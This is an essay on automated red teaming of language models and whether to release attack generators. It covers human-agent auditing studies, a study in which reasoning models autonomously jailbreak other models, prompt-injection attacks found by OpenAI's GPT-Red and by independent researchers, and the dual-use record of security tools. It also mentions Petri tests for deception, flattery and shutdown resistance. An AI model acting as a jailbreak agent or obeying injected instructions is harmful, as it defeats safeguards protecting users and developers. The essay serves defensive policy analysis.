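In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system for sharing auditing work between people and AI agents. They based it on earlier research and 15 consultations with three practitioners who had audited AI systems for online shopping.

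| Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing attacks | An agent suggests, a person decides |
| Reading replies and deciding what to try next | A person |
| Identifying failures | An agent flags them, a person confirms |
| Writing the report | An agent drafts it, a person edits |
| Combining reports | An agent |
| Deciding which failures matter | A person |

The team then tested the system with 71 students from one course at a US university, most of whom had never done any red teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes attacking a shopping assistant with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. The average attack success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Individual students also tried a wider range of attacks with help, although the class as a whole covered every type without it.

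The students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, so some of the increase may reflect the agents' influence on their judgement. One agent reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and the students' label for the type of failure matched the agent's in 96% of those 275. Yet the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful attacks. They also rated 133 attempts as high or critical in severity, including at least 82 that they did not consider successful. A smaller mismatch of the same kind occurred without the agents, so the ratings may partly describe how serious the attempted harm was. Even so, it seems unlikely that the students carefully considered every label they submitted.

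Park and colleagues' design gave students the final say on every report, but the students submitted 150 of the 160 agent-drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the assisted reports. The students had only a few minutes and nothing at stake, so professionals might take more care, but time pressure is common in professional work too.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shopping. One wanted to add generated attacks to her team's test set, with people still defining the areas of concern and interpreting the results. Others wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked.

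The practitioners also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents. They asked when someone had last updated the attack strategies, why an agent had suggested a particular attack, and whether its suggestions were becoming too similar. One said of the profession, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Four people from one industry cannot represent the whole field, but their request to evaluate the agents is reasonable. In this study, the agents and the shopping assistant all ran on models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, so the agents may have shared some of the assistant's blind spots.

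### A show of safety

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without doing much to protect them. Companies published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, and they had no common standard for what to disclose. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective work in private, but object that outsiders can't tell whether they do.

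Automation could make superficial safety testing look more convincing. A developer can now report that its model resisted a million attacks without disclosing that most were variations on a few ideas, or that the attacker model refused to write the dangerous ones. Ren and colleagues, drawing on research into organisations, describe how safety checks can become formalities when their benefits are hard to measure. This can easily happen with automated tests because they are cheap to run.

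Developers reply that automation supplements human testers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe manual, automated and mixed testing as complementary methods, all of which OpenAI uses. Outside experts can contribute knowledge of regional politics, culture, law or medicine. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers found GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. Red teamers also found that some indirect descriptions got past the safeguards against sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the company strengthened those safeguards before release.

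The DALL-E test changed the product, which is good evidence against the charge that red teaming is only for show. It doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure, because Ahmad and colleagues only list details that a developer might choose to publish. A policy of using models to supplement human testers also doesn't guarantee that those testers will have much influence, as the 150 unedited reports show. To judge their influence, an outsider would need to know how many people worked on a test, what they could overrule, and which of their findings led to changes.

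### Who answers for a missed failure

Suppose a pharmacy company releases a chatbot after an automated test finds no serious flaws, and the chatbot then tells a customer to combine two medicines that are dangerous together. One firm made the testing tool, a contractor ran it, and the pharmacy company relied on the report. Each of them may have done fairly well. If the attacker model had an 80% chance of triggering the flaw, the judge model an 80% chance of recognising it and the contractor a 90% chance of passing it on, then the chance that the company would hear about it was

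0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576

The company would therefore miss the flaw 42% of the time, although no single step fails more than 20% of the time. Each party could then blame the other two.

The pharmacy company bears the most responsibility. It chose to release the chatbot, it profits from it, and it could have delayed the release or limited what the chatbot discusses. Buying a test doesn't transfer that decision to the seller. At least one legal ruling is consistent with this view. In 2024, as Gillespie and colleagues mention, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement its customer-service chatbot made to a customer. But the ruling doesn't settle what a firm that sells or runs tests might owe.

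The toolmaker should be responsible for its claims. If it advertises complete coverage while knowing that its attacker model refuses to write certain attacks, it shares the blame for failures in those areas. Dreadnode, by contrast, said that its evaluations on weapons and child safety were unfinished. When a toolmaker discloses a gap like this, anyone who treats a clean report as covering those subjects is at fault.

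The contractor is responsible for choosing suitable goals, checking the logs and reporting what the test left out. But this responsibility has to match the contractor's power. A contractor who must approve hundreds of drafted reports a day and has no authority to delay a release is a reviewer in name only, and blaming them would mostly protect the people who set the workload.

No test can find everything, so a developer can fairly deny blame for a flaw that a careful test missed. It may still owe compensation, because it took the risk for profit and the customer had no say in it. A stronger objection to holding developers liable is that they may prefer not to look for flaws if test results can be used against them. Courts and regulators can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to test as a fault in itself, and by being more lenient with a developer that tested carefully, disclosed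 the limits of its tests and fixed what it found.

Feffer and colleagues list questions for red-teaming exercises, several of which would help assign responsibility in advance: how much risk is acceptable, who must fix the flaws, and how the organisation will hold that person to account. The contractor also needs to keep the full log and record which versions of the tool and target it used, so that the parties can trace a missed failure to the choice of goals, the attacker model, the judge model or the report.

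## Why an attack generator is dual use, and how to weigh the risk

An attack generator is dual use, meaning it serves both defence and attack, so anyone who builds one has to consider people who would use it without the target's permission. A jailbreak works equally well for a tester and a criminal, who differ only in what they do with the model's answer. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, give the port scanner as an older example. Security teams use it to find and close open entry points on a computer network, but criminals can use it to get in.

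Many ordinary security tools are dual use, so being dual use doesn't by itself make an attack generator a mistake to release. The risk depends largely on what attackers could do without the tool and how soon the models it targets can be changed. Both vary with what the tool's developer releases.

### Four things a developer might release

A developer could publish a set of working attacks, the software that runs attacks, a trained attacker model, or a paper that describes the method. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. A paper describing the method mainly helps very capable people who had not quite worked it out. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper,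 and a trained model helps people who could not afford the training.

The table applies this to attack generators and adds sets of attacks.

| What the developer releases | Who gains most | How long attackers benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Paper describing a method | Skilled people who had not thought of it | Often long, because the method can produce new attacks when old ones fail |
| Set of working attacks | Anyone who can copy text | Until developers fix the targets |
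| Software that runs attacks | People who could use it but not build it | As long as someone adds new methods or connects a better model |
| Trained attacker model | People without the money or computing power to train one | Until targets learn to resist it, or longer if its users retrain it |

A set of attacks may take very little skill to use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, each a template that a user can apply to a request without the help of a language model. A set of test goals is much less dangerous, because it lists what a model should refuse but not how to get past the refusal. *AJAR* (2026) distinguishes collections that standardise goals and labels, such as HarmBench, from software that runs attacks, such as PyRIT and EasyJailbreak.

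Turning a paper into a working tool is taking less time. *RedDarwin* (2026) describes an agent framework that turned 47 jailbreak methods into programs an agent can run. The agent then improved single methods, combined several, and looked for new ones. The resulting attacks worked on leading models that were not used to develop them. Publishing a full description but withholding the code may therefore delay misuse less than it would have a few years ago.

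In OpenAI's replica of the prompt injection contest, software made an ordinary model a better attacker, and the specially trained GPT-Red did better still. In another experiment, the attacker was a helpful-only model with no special training. With the same number of queries to the target, it succeeded more often when the software let it revise its attacks than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. So software alone can help an attacker who already has a good general model, but a trained attacker model is probably more valuable to obtain.

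### How quickly the benefit to attackers fades

An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct prompt injection. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who had copied the attacks would have seen most of them fail on the newer model.

On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. That improvement came from training new models, which takes months. A developer can add a filter much sooner, but a filter that recognises particular attacks may miss new ones from the same attacker model. The attacker model can also learn from the new target, as Yin and colleagues' attacker did.

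When a developer fixes a model that it hosts, all its users get the fix at once. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish an improved version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. MIT Technology Review reports that outside researchers devised an attack very similar to the class GPT-Red found, for a contest, launched in August 2025, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Existing copies of that model will remain as vulnerable as they were unless the people who run them add protection.

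This probably matters more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Someone with their own copy of a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a jailbreak gives them little they couldn't already get. But a company that runs its customer service on an old open-weight model could stay exposed to prompt injection for years without knowing it. The company could replace the model or limit what the model can do, but nobody can do this for every company at once.

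### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if they didn't already know about the problem, if publication leads more people to work on it, and if there is an effective fix that is easy to distribute.

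Flaws in ordinary software often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The researcher who published it saw no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system. He came from computer security, where publishing such methods was normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker that protects better against nuclear weapons.

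Shevlane and Dafoe expected much of AI to resemble locks, whose flaws are hard to fix, more than software, which can be updated. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They presented the argument as preliminary and had no measurements to test it.

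The case for publishing an attack generator seems stronger than Shevlane and Dafoe's general conclusion about AI suggests, but weaker than the case for publishing an ordinary software flaw. An attack shows developers what to train against, and they can update a hosted language model centrally, whereas a centrifuge design offers a defender almost nothing. But training usually makes an attack less likely to succeed without removing the weakness, and models that people have already downloaded are about as hard to fix as locks.

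### The argument against release

The argument against releasing an attack generator has four premises:

1. The tool works on systems that people actually use.
2. It adds to what attackers can already do.
3. Attackers will use it before defences improve.
4. The harm they then do is serious.

If all four are true, release will cause serious harm that would not otherwise have happened. It could still be justified if it prevented more harm than it caused.

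Researchers often attack a model without the protections of a finished product. A company can filter answers and detect and ban suspicious accounts, so a laboratory success rate may overstate how well an attack tool works on real systems. This is a good reason to test the tool against a complete product before estimating its risk, but some attacks do work against complete products. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. GPT-Red also succeeded against a working vending machine.

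The marginal risk of an attack generator is the harm its release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Developers who favour release often argue that this risk is small because attackers have other methods, or because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that it matters what attackers could find for themselves, but they reject the argument about other teams. If every team reasons that its own paper makes little difference, the field may publish a lot of dangerous material without anyone having decided to. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

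Other researchers also found the new class of attack that GPT-Red discovered, which is some evidence that outsiders can find such attacks for themselves. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red had found its version before those researchers first mentioned theirs. But the researchers were skilled enough to win a contest, so their success is little evidence of what a less capable criminal would have found.

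### Ordinary models as attackers

A better test of marginal risk is whether models that anyone can use are already good attackers. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, and none was specially trained to attack. The researchers gave each attacker written instructions and a harmful request, then let it talk to a target model for ten turns without further help.

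The researchers tested nine target models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with 70 requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime, self-harm and weapons. The 2,520 conversations produced 25,200 replies from the targets. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. A 5 was meant for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the judges.

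The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score, which gave each request 360 chances to succeed. The rate therefore doesn't measure how likely a particular attacker is to break a particular target.

| Attacker | Target | Requests with a top-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|
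| Any of the four | Any of the nine | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Any of the nine | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Any of the nine | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Any of the nine | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | Any of the nine | 12.9% |
| Any of the four | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Any of the four | GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Any of the four | o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Any of the four | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

Even the rates for single targets combine four attackers and ten turns, so each request had 40 chances to draw a top-scoring reply. Claude 4 Sonnet gave one to only two of the 70 requests. With so few requests, the true rate is uncertain, and an earlier version of the study, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8%. Single replies rarely got the top score, with shares ranging from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

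The conversations clearly made a difference. When the team put the 70 requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most top-scoring replies, did so for only about 4% of requests. The team also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as an attacker on ten of the requests, and only four of the 900 replies it drew from the targets got the top score. This one comparison is not enough to support the conclusion by Hagendorff and colleagues that reasoning ability is essential for a high success rate. Replies to DeepSeek-V3 had an average score of 0.885, higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model that often revealed its strategy to the target or lost track of its role.

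The study also doesn't show that a person with no expertise can just ask a model to attack. The attacker did not seem able to succeed when its instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The full instructions suggested kinds of persuasion and explained how to respond to refusals, and the team had refined them through extensive testing. The attackers mostly used the suggested approaches and showed little creativity. Much of the necessary skill was therefore in the instructions, which are short and easy to copy. The journal version withholds them, although the preprint included them.

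*AutoRISE* (2026) gives further evidence that an attacker does not need a specially trained model. Its attacker is a coding agent that repeatedly revises a program containing an attack strategy, using scores and comments from three judge models. This requires only paid access to existing models. Against models the agent had not used while developing its strategy, its success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the best of eight established methods.

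If ordinary models are good enough attackers, withholding a special tool prevents less harm, but it also means that products with huge numbers of users can already attack other models. Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to act as jailbreak agents, as well as to resist jailbreaks. Such training would also hinder legitimate testers, and people could undo it in open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. The ability to attack is hard to train away because it tends to rise with general ability.

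Whether an ordinary attacker is good enough also depends on the target. The targets in the Hagendorff study date from 2024 and 2025, and even then one resisted nearly all the requests. Against stronger targets, special training can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-Red. MIT Technology Review quotes Christopher Choquette-Choo, one of its developers, as saying that training such a model is "not a trivial thing". Few criminals could afford the computing power that OpenAI used. But Yin and colleagues' very small attacker also succeeded against GPT-5.6 models, so cost may be a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggests. Releasing a tool seems to help attackers little against weakly protected models, but it may help them a lot against the best-protected ones.

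### Models that need no jailbreak

An attacker may not need to break a well-protected model if another model will answer the same question. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming services, put 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyber misuse to six models. The requests covered eight kinds of attacker capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

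Oathout and colleagues report that an open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. That is about 814 violating answers from the open-weight model and at most 18 from each of the best two closed ones. Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing a developer's harmless security question protects no one, because an attacker will turn to a more permissive model.

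The comparison supports the view that jailbreaking a closed model often adds little, but it has several weaknesses as evidence. Scale does not name the models, and the 44% figure is only for the worst of them, so other open-weight models may refuse much more often. Each request was a single message, so the low rates for closed models don't show how well those models would resist an attacker model that keeps trying. Scale also has a commercial interest in the subject.

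A closed model may also be worth breaking because the strongest ones are generally more capable than open-weight models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that jailbreaking these models doesn't make them lose their capabilities. A criminal can get help with a simple task from whichever model is most willing, but a tool that breaks the best models also gives them help with tasks that permissive open-weight models can't do.

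### Speed and severity

Developers may be able to respond to a release before many attackers use it. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety instruction to the end of every message the target received. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker on ten requests, only five of 900 attempts then led to a top-scoring reply, and the average score was 0.86, compared with 1.84 in the main experiment. A company could quickly add such an instruction to a hosted product, but someone running a downloaded model could leave it out. The team did not measure how many harmless requests the target would also refuse, and an attacker that knew about the instruction might find a way around it.

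The severity of the harm is also open to dispute. A judge model can give a high score to instructions that don't work. Hagendorff and colleagues checked the truth of some answers by hand, but they couldn't check them all or run every piece of harmful code. Other answers may repeat what the reader could find in a library book. Oathout and colleagues propose a more useful measure, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives an explanation must still write the code and find a victim, but with working code only the second step remains.

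Some misuse is serious. Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. A state-sponsored group probably has the skill to build its own tools, so it may gain less from a release than a small criminal gang would. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. Many others have less talent and computing power, and a published tool may help them more.

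### A worked comparison

A simple formula can compare the harm that a release adds with the harm that it prevents. Suppose that attackers make N attempts a month to get harmful help from a model and that each success causes harm H. They succeed at a rate of p₀ without the tool and p₁ with it. After release, the developer takes t months to fix the model. The success rate then falls to p₂ for another T months, after which a new model replaces it. If the developer would not have found the flaws without the release, then

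net expected harm = N × H × [(p₁ − p₀) × t − (p₀ − p₂) × T]

A positive result means release does more harm than good. The numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, and each success costs its victims $5,000. The tool raises the success rate from 2% to 6% for two months, and then the fix lowers it to 1% for the next twelve. Release adds 80 successful attacks and prevents 120, a net reduction of 40 that saves victims $200,000.

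| Invented case | Attacks added | Attacks prevented | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 80 | 120 | −40 |
| Tool adds little (p₁ = 2.5%) | 10 | 120 | −110 |
| Fix takes four months | 160 | 120 | +40 |
| Fix is weak (p₂ = 1.8%) | 80 | 24 | +56 |
| No fix for all fourteen months | 560 | 0 | +560 |

The answer is most sensitive to how long the fix takes and how well it works. If the other starting numbers stay the same, release does net harm when the fix takes more than three months. The last row resembles an open-weight model that users download and never replace.

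The severity of each attack doesn't change the answer here, because H multiplies both sides of the comparison. If each success cost $50,000, release would still save $2 million. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly note that higher stakes amplify the consequences of disclosure, good or bad. Severity does matter if the attacks added are of a worse kind than those prevented, or if one of them could do damage that no later fix would make up for. It also affects how sure a developer should be of the other numbers before acting.

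The formula leaves out some important effects. An easy-to-use tool may attract people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack. If it brought in another 1,000 attempts a month during the two months before the fix, it would add 200 successful attacks instead of 80, and release would do net harm. If ordinary models already find nearly everything the tool does, the developer could have used them instead, so the benefit of release would be smaller than the second row indicates.

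Researchers can also share an attack generator privately with the developer instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. In the starting example, the developer could then make the same fix and prevent the same 120 attacks, without the 80 that publication adds. Publishing is therefore the better choice only if it has some further advantage, such as reaching hundreds of companies that nobody could contact one by one or pressuring a developer that ignores private warnings.

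### If someone steals the attacker model

Withholding an attacker model does not remove the risk, because someone could steal it. OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes GPT-Red as a hazard partly because of concern that malicious actors could obtain it. The entry classes it as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had occurred.

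A thief might copy the model's parameters, perhaps with an employee's help. ITPro lists several protections that OpenAI uses for tools that could help attackers, including access controls, monitoring, insider-threat detection, and egress controls, which restrict the data that can leave a network. A large model's parameters fill a very big file, so a transfer should be fairly easy to notice. But a set of the model's best attacks could fit in an email, so the attacks would be an easier target if only the model were protected.

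People can also imitate a model without stealing it by training another model on many of its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. GPT-Red is not easy to copy this way while only OpenAI's staff can use it, but distillation would become a concern if the company offered outsiders access. Capable models can also cause harm outside a company without being stolen, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. Scientific American reports that one of the models involved was unreleased.

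A stolen attacker model might work less well for a thief than for its developer. During training, GPT-Red often received detailed information about the target, sometimes including a full record of its actions, which commercial products may not show to outsiders. The thief would also need enough computing power to run it. But if the theft went unnoticed, nobody would know to prepare for the attacks. With the invented numbers above, a 10% chance of a theft that gave attackers the tool for all fourteen months would add 56 successful attacks on average.

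Much of that harm could fall on other companies. OpenAI has trained its own models against GPT-Red, but competitors that haven't seen its attacks can't prepare for them in the same way. A developer that keeps an attacker model to itself could reduce this risk by privately sharing example attacks with other developers, although someone could steal any of the extra copies.

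## Publishing, publishing in part, or withholding

Developers of attack generators differ in what they release. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic let anyone download theirs, while OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for its own staff. Some researchers publish a method and its results but leave out the attacks. Testers also have to decide what to publish about the flaws they find, and they can decide this separately from whether to release the tool.

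### Open release

Before tools like garak existed, security teams that wanted to test a language model mostly had to adapt code published with research papers. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that this held back even experienced professionals, because much of the code needed significant changes before it would run on another model. Skilled testers were also scarce, and they learned most of what they knew from online communities. NVIDIA's team therefore released garak under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, partly so that non-experts could check a model for specific weaknesses. Open release matters most to small defenders, such as a shop that runs a chatbot on another company's model and can't afford a red team.

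Microsoft gives a similar reason for releasing PyRIT, the software its own red team uses. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the company wanted other organisations to be able to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Microsoft's team had already used the tool to move from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation. *PyRIT* (2024), the paper that introduced the software, adds that the tool works with many models and platforms and that its developers hope outsiders will contribute to it. Microsoft's team also acknowledges that a more powerful tool can cause greater damage as well as greater benefit.

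Other developers build on these releases. Dreadnode's agent now has more than 450 ways of rewording a prompt, some of which Dheekonda and colleagues took from PyRIT. The garak team built published jailbreak research into its scanner. Each release adds to a shared stock of methods that helps later testers but is equally open to attackers.

The justification for publishing *HarmBench* is different. Researchers can't compare attack methods unless they test them in the same way, so a benchmark that only its developers could run would not solve the problem. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and showed that changing only the maximum length of the target's answers could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. They released 510 harmful behaviours to use as test goals, along with code that fixes the length of the answers, and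 ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They also trained their own judge model, because a commercial one can change without warning or disappear within a year.

The same team used one of the automated attacks to train a more resistant model. The attack then succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against this model, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant one. The improvement was smaller against other kinds of attack. The experiment shows that attack tools can help defenders, but not that the tools had to be released, because the team already had them.

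Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to allow more outside scrutiny of AI models, arguing that no single organisation can examine every way an AI system might fail. In Petri, an auditor model talks to a target model in simulated situations, and a judge model scores the conversations for conduct such as deception, flattery, resistance to shutdown and cooperation with harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave a government body a way to check Anthropic's own model.

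Openness also lets people check the tool. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a technical post, five models took turns as auditor and judge in tests of 14 models. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anyone who suspects such a bias can rerun the tests with a different judge, and Anthropic asks for reproductions and negative results. Its early results put its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead of GPT-5, which gave outsiders an obvious reason to doubt them. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

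The post's list of limitations doesn't mention misuse, but it does say that Petri relies on people for good ideas because the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios. That would have made Petri less useful to an unskilled attacker, but users can connect newer models, so this limitation may not last.

### Holding back the attacks

Researchers who worry about misuse can publish their method and success rates without the text that makes the attack work. Hagendorff and colleagues left the attackers' instructions out of the journal version of their study, but the preprint had already included them, and saved copies can't be recalled. Researchers therefore have to decide what to withhold before they release the first public draft.

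HarmBench is an open release, but it too leaves some things out. Mazeika and colleagues removed details from their test goals that might have helped someone cause harm. To test whether a model reproduces copyrighted text, they released only hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. A tester hashes the model's answer and looks for a match, but can't recover the original text from the hashes. Hashes work well for checking what a model produces, but they can't replace the text of an attack, because a tester has to send the target the actual words. Mazeika and colleagues accept that even their trimmed release could inform more sophisticated attacks.

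When a paper leaves out its attacks, outsiders can't rerun the experiment exactly, so they can't easily tell whether a high success rate came from a strong attack or a lenient judge. They can still test the method by writing their own attacks, but if those fail, it might only mean that they were worse than the originals.

### Withholding GPT-Red

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys because it deliberately trained GPT-Red to have malicious abilities. The separation is meant to keep those abilities from attackers while the deployed models still benefit from training against GPT-Red. OpenAI is also confident that GPT-Red is stronger than any copy someone else might build, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's researchers had worked on the model for more than a year with the computing resources of one of the world's richest companies.

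OpenAI withheld the trained attacker model, most of its attacks and most of the training material, but published a paper explaining how the attacker and its targets train together, how the rewards work and how ordinary tasks become training scenarios. The paper also prints sample attacks, including eight chosen at random, each of which worked on an older OpenAI model but not on GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced GPT-Red about a week after releasing GPT-5.6, so it had protected its newest model first. But in some examples the older model is GPT-5.5, which had been OpenAI's best until shortly before, and anyone still using it may have been exposed to similar attacks.

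In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe a similar kind of attack that they found independently, which offers a way to test OpenAI's claim about copies. Two of the three researchers list no institution, and the third is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their paper appeared in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's, and they have made their code public. They did not train an attacker model, but their attack succeeded on about 60% of harmful requests across six OpenAI models that almost always resisted the same requests without it.

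A note in OpenAI's paper now acknowledges the work of Ye and colleagues as concurrent. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that its discovery came first, but the order matters little for the decision about release. Ye and colleagues found one kind of attack, while GPT-Red produces many kinds and adapts them to different targets, so their independent discovery doesn't show that a small team could build a system equal to GPT-Red.

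Withholding GPT-Red could not keep one of its best-publicised discoveries out of other hands. A criminal who has one working attack doesn't need a system that can produce thousands. OpenAI put a year of effort into GPT-Red, but Yin and colleagues' very small attacker suggests that building an attacker may take less. Others may well find it hard to build an equal to GPT-Red, as claimed, but that difficulty offers less protection than it seems to.

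Withholding also has drawbacks for defenders. A small company can't use GPT-Red on its own chatbot, and outside researchers can't check OpenAI's figures by running the same attacks. They can only test the resulting models with other attackers, as Yin and colleagues did.

### The record of earlier security tools

People in computer security have argued for decades about releasing attack tools. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network for known security holes. The wave of break-ins that newspapers had warned of did not follow. SATAN reported holes without exploiting them, administrators could run it as easily as intruders could, and fixes for many of the holes already existed.

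A language-model scanner with a fixed library of attacks resembles SATAN in that it mostly looks for known weaknesses, but those weaknesses can be harder to fix. An administrator could close most of the holes SATAN found, while a company that finds its chatbot vulnerable to an old jailbreak may only be able to add a filter or wait for a better model.

Metasploit, which H. D. Moore launched in 2003, went further by collecting working attacks in one free program. Security teams use it to check whether fixes work. The fear that free attack code would make networks indefensible has not come true, but criminals use Metasploit too. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found Metasploit or Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool, on about a quarter of the servers it had identified as controlling malware.

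Derczynski and colleagues compare garak to Metasploit because contributors can add new attacks to either one. The comparison is fair for skill, since both tools save the user from writing an attack, but less apt for consequences. A Metasploit attack can give an intruder control of a computer, while a jailbreak usually yields only text, whose danger depends on what information the model can provide. A prompt injection against an agent with access to email or payments is closer to a Metasploit attack.

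Cobalt Strike has the worst record of the three, although it was never free. It imitates an intruder already inside a network. Its owners screened buyers, but criminals obtained cracked copies, and ransomware gangs used them widely, including against hospitals. In 2023 Microsoft, the tool's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group won a US court order to disrupt the servers running these copies. A police operation the following year took down 593 of the 690 internet addresses it had flagged.

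Cobalt Strike shows that screening buyers gives limited protection once each buyer has a copy. GPT-Red is different as long as nobody outside OpenAI has a copy. The Cobalt Strike case doesn't mean that restricting a tool encourages misuse, since criminals wanted the tool because it was good and might have used it more if it had been free.

Since 2025, developers have also released programs in which a language model directs existing hacking tools. Within hours of the release of one such program, HexStrike AI, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against new flaws in Citrix equipment, according to the security company Check Point. Some claimed success, but forum posts alone don't confirm a break-in. Villager, a similar program from China, had more than 10,000 downloads in about two months, though download counts don't show who used it or why. The researchers who reported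 it feared that criminals would adopt it as they had Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for security testing. In early 2026 the security company Team Cymru linked another open-source program, CyberStrikeAI, to a campaign against Fortinet firewalls, which is stronger evidence of misuse than forum posts or download counts.

These programs use a language model to attack computers, not other language models, so they are weak evidence of how often jailbreak tools cause harm. They are better evidence of how an agent can reduce the skill its user needs, because it does much of the expert work of choosing and combining the tools. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's agent does this too.

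It is unclear whether criminals have used PyRIT, garak, HarmBench or Petri. The papers that introduced these tools came out too early to report such use. A lack of later reports would also be weak evidence of safety, because a company whose chatbot is successfully attacked sees the messages it received, not the program that wrote them. Misuse of ordinary hacking tools is much better documented than misuse of attack generators, perhaps partly because investigators can identify hacking tools more easily.

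### How coordinated disclosure works

A developer can keep a tool secret and publish every flaw it finds, or give the tool away and keep the findings private. For findings, computer security has a well-established practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developer and allows time for a fix before publishing. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw, doing no more than is necessary to show that it is real.
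2. The finder reports it privately, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce it.
3. The developer confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The two sides agree on a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of flaw-finders, normally allows 90 days.
5. The developer prepares a fix and distributes it.
6. The finder publishes an account of the flaw, often leaving out some details until most users have installed the fix.

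If the developer doesn't respond, the finder can ask an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center to help, or publish when the deadline passes. The deadline gives the developer time to act and prevents it from suppressing the report.

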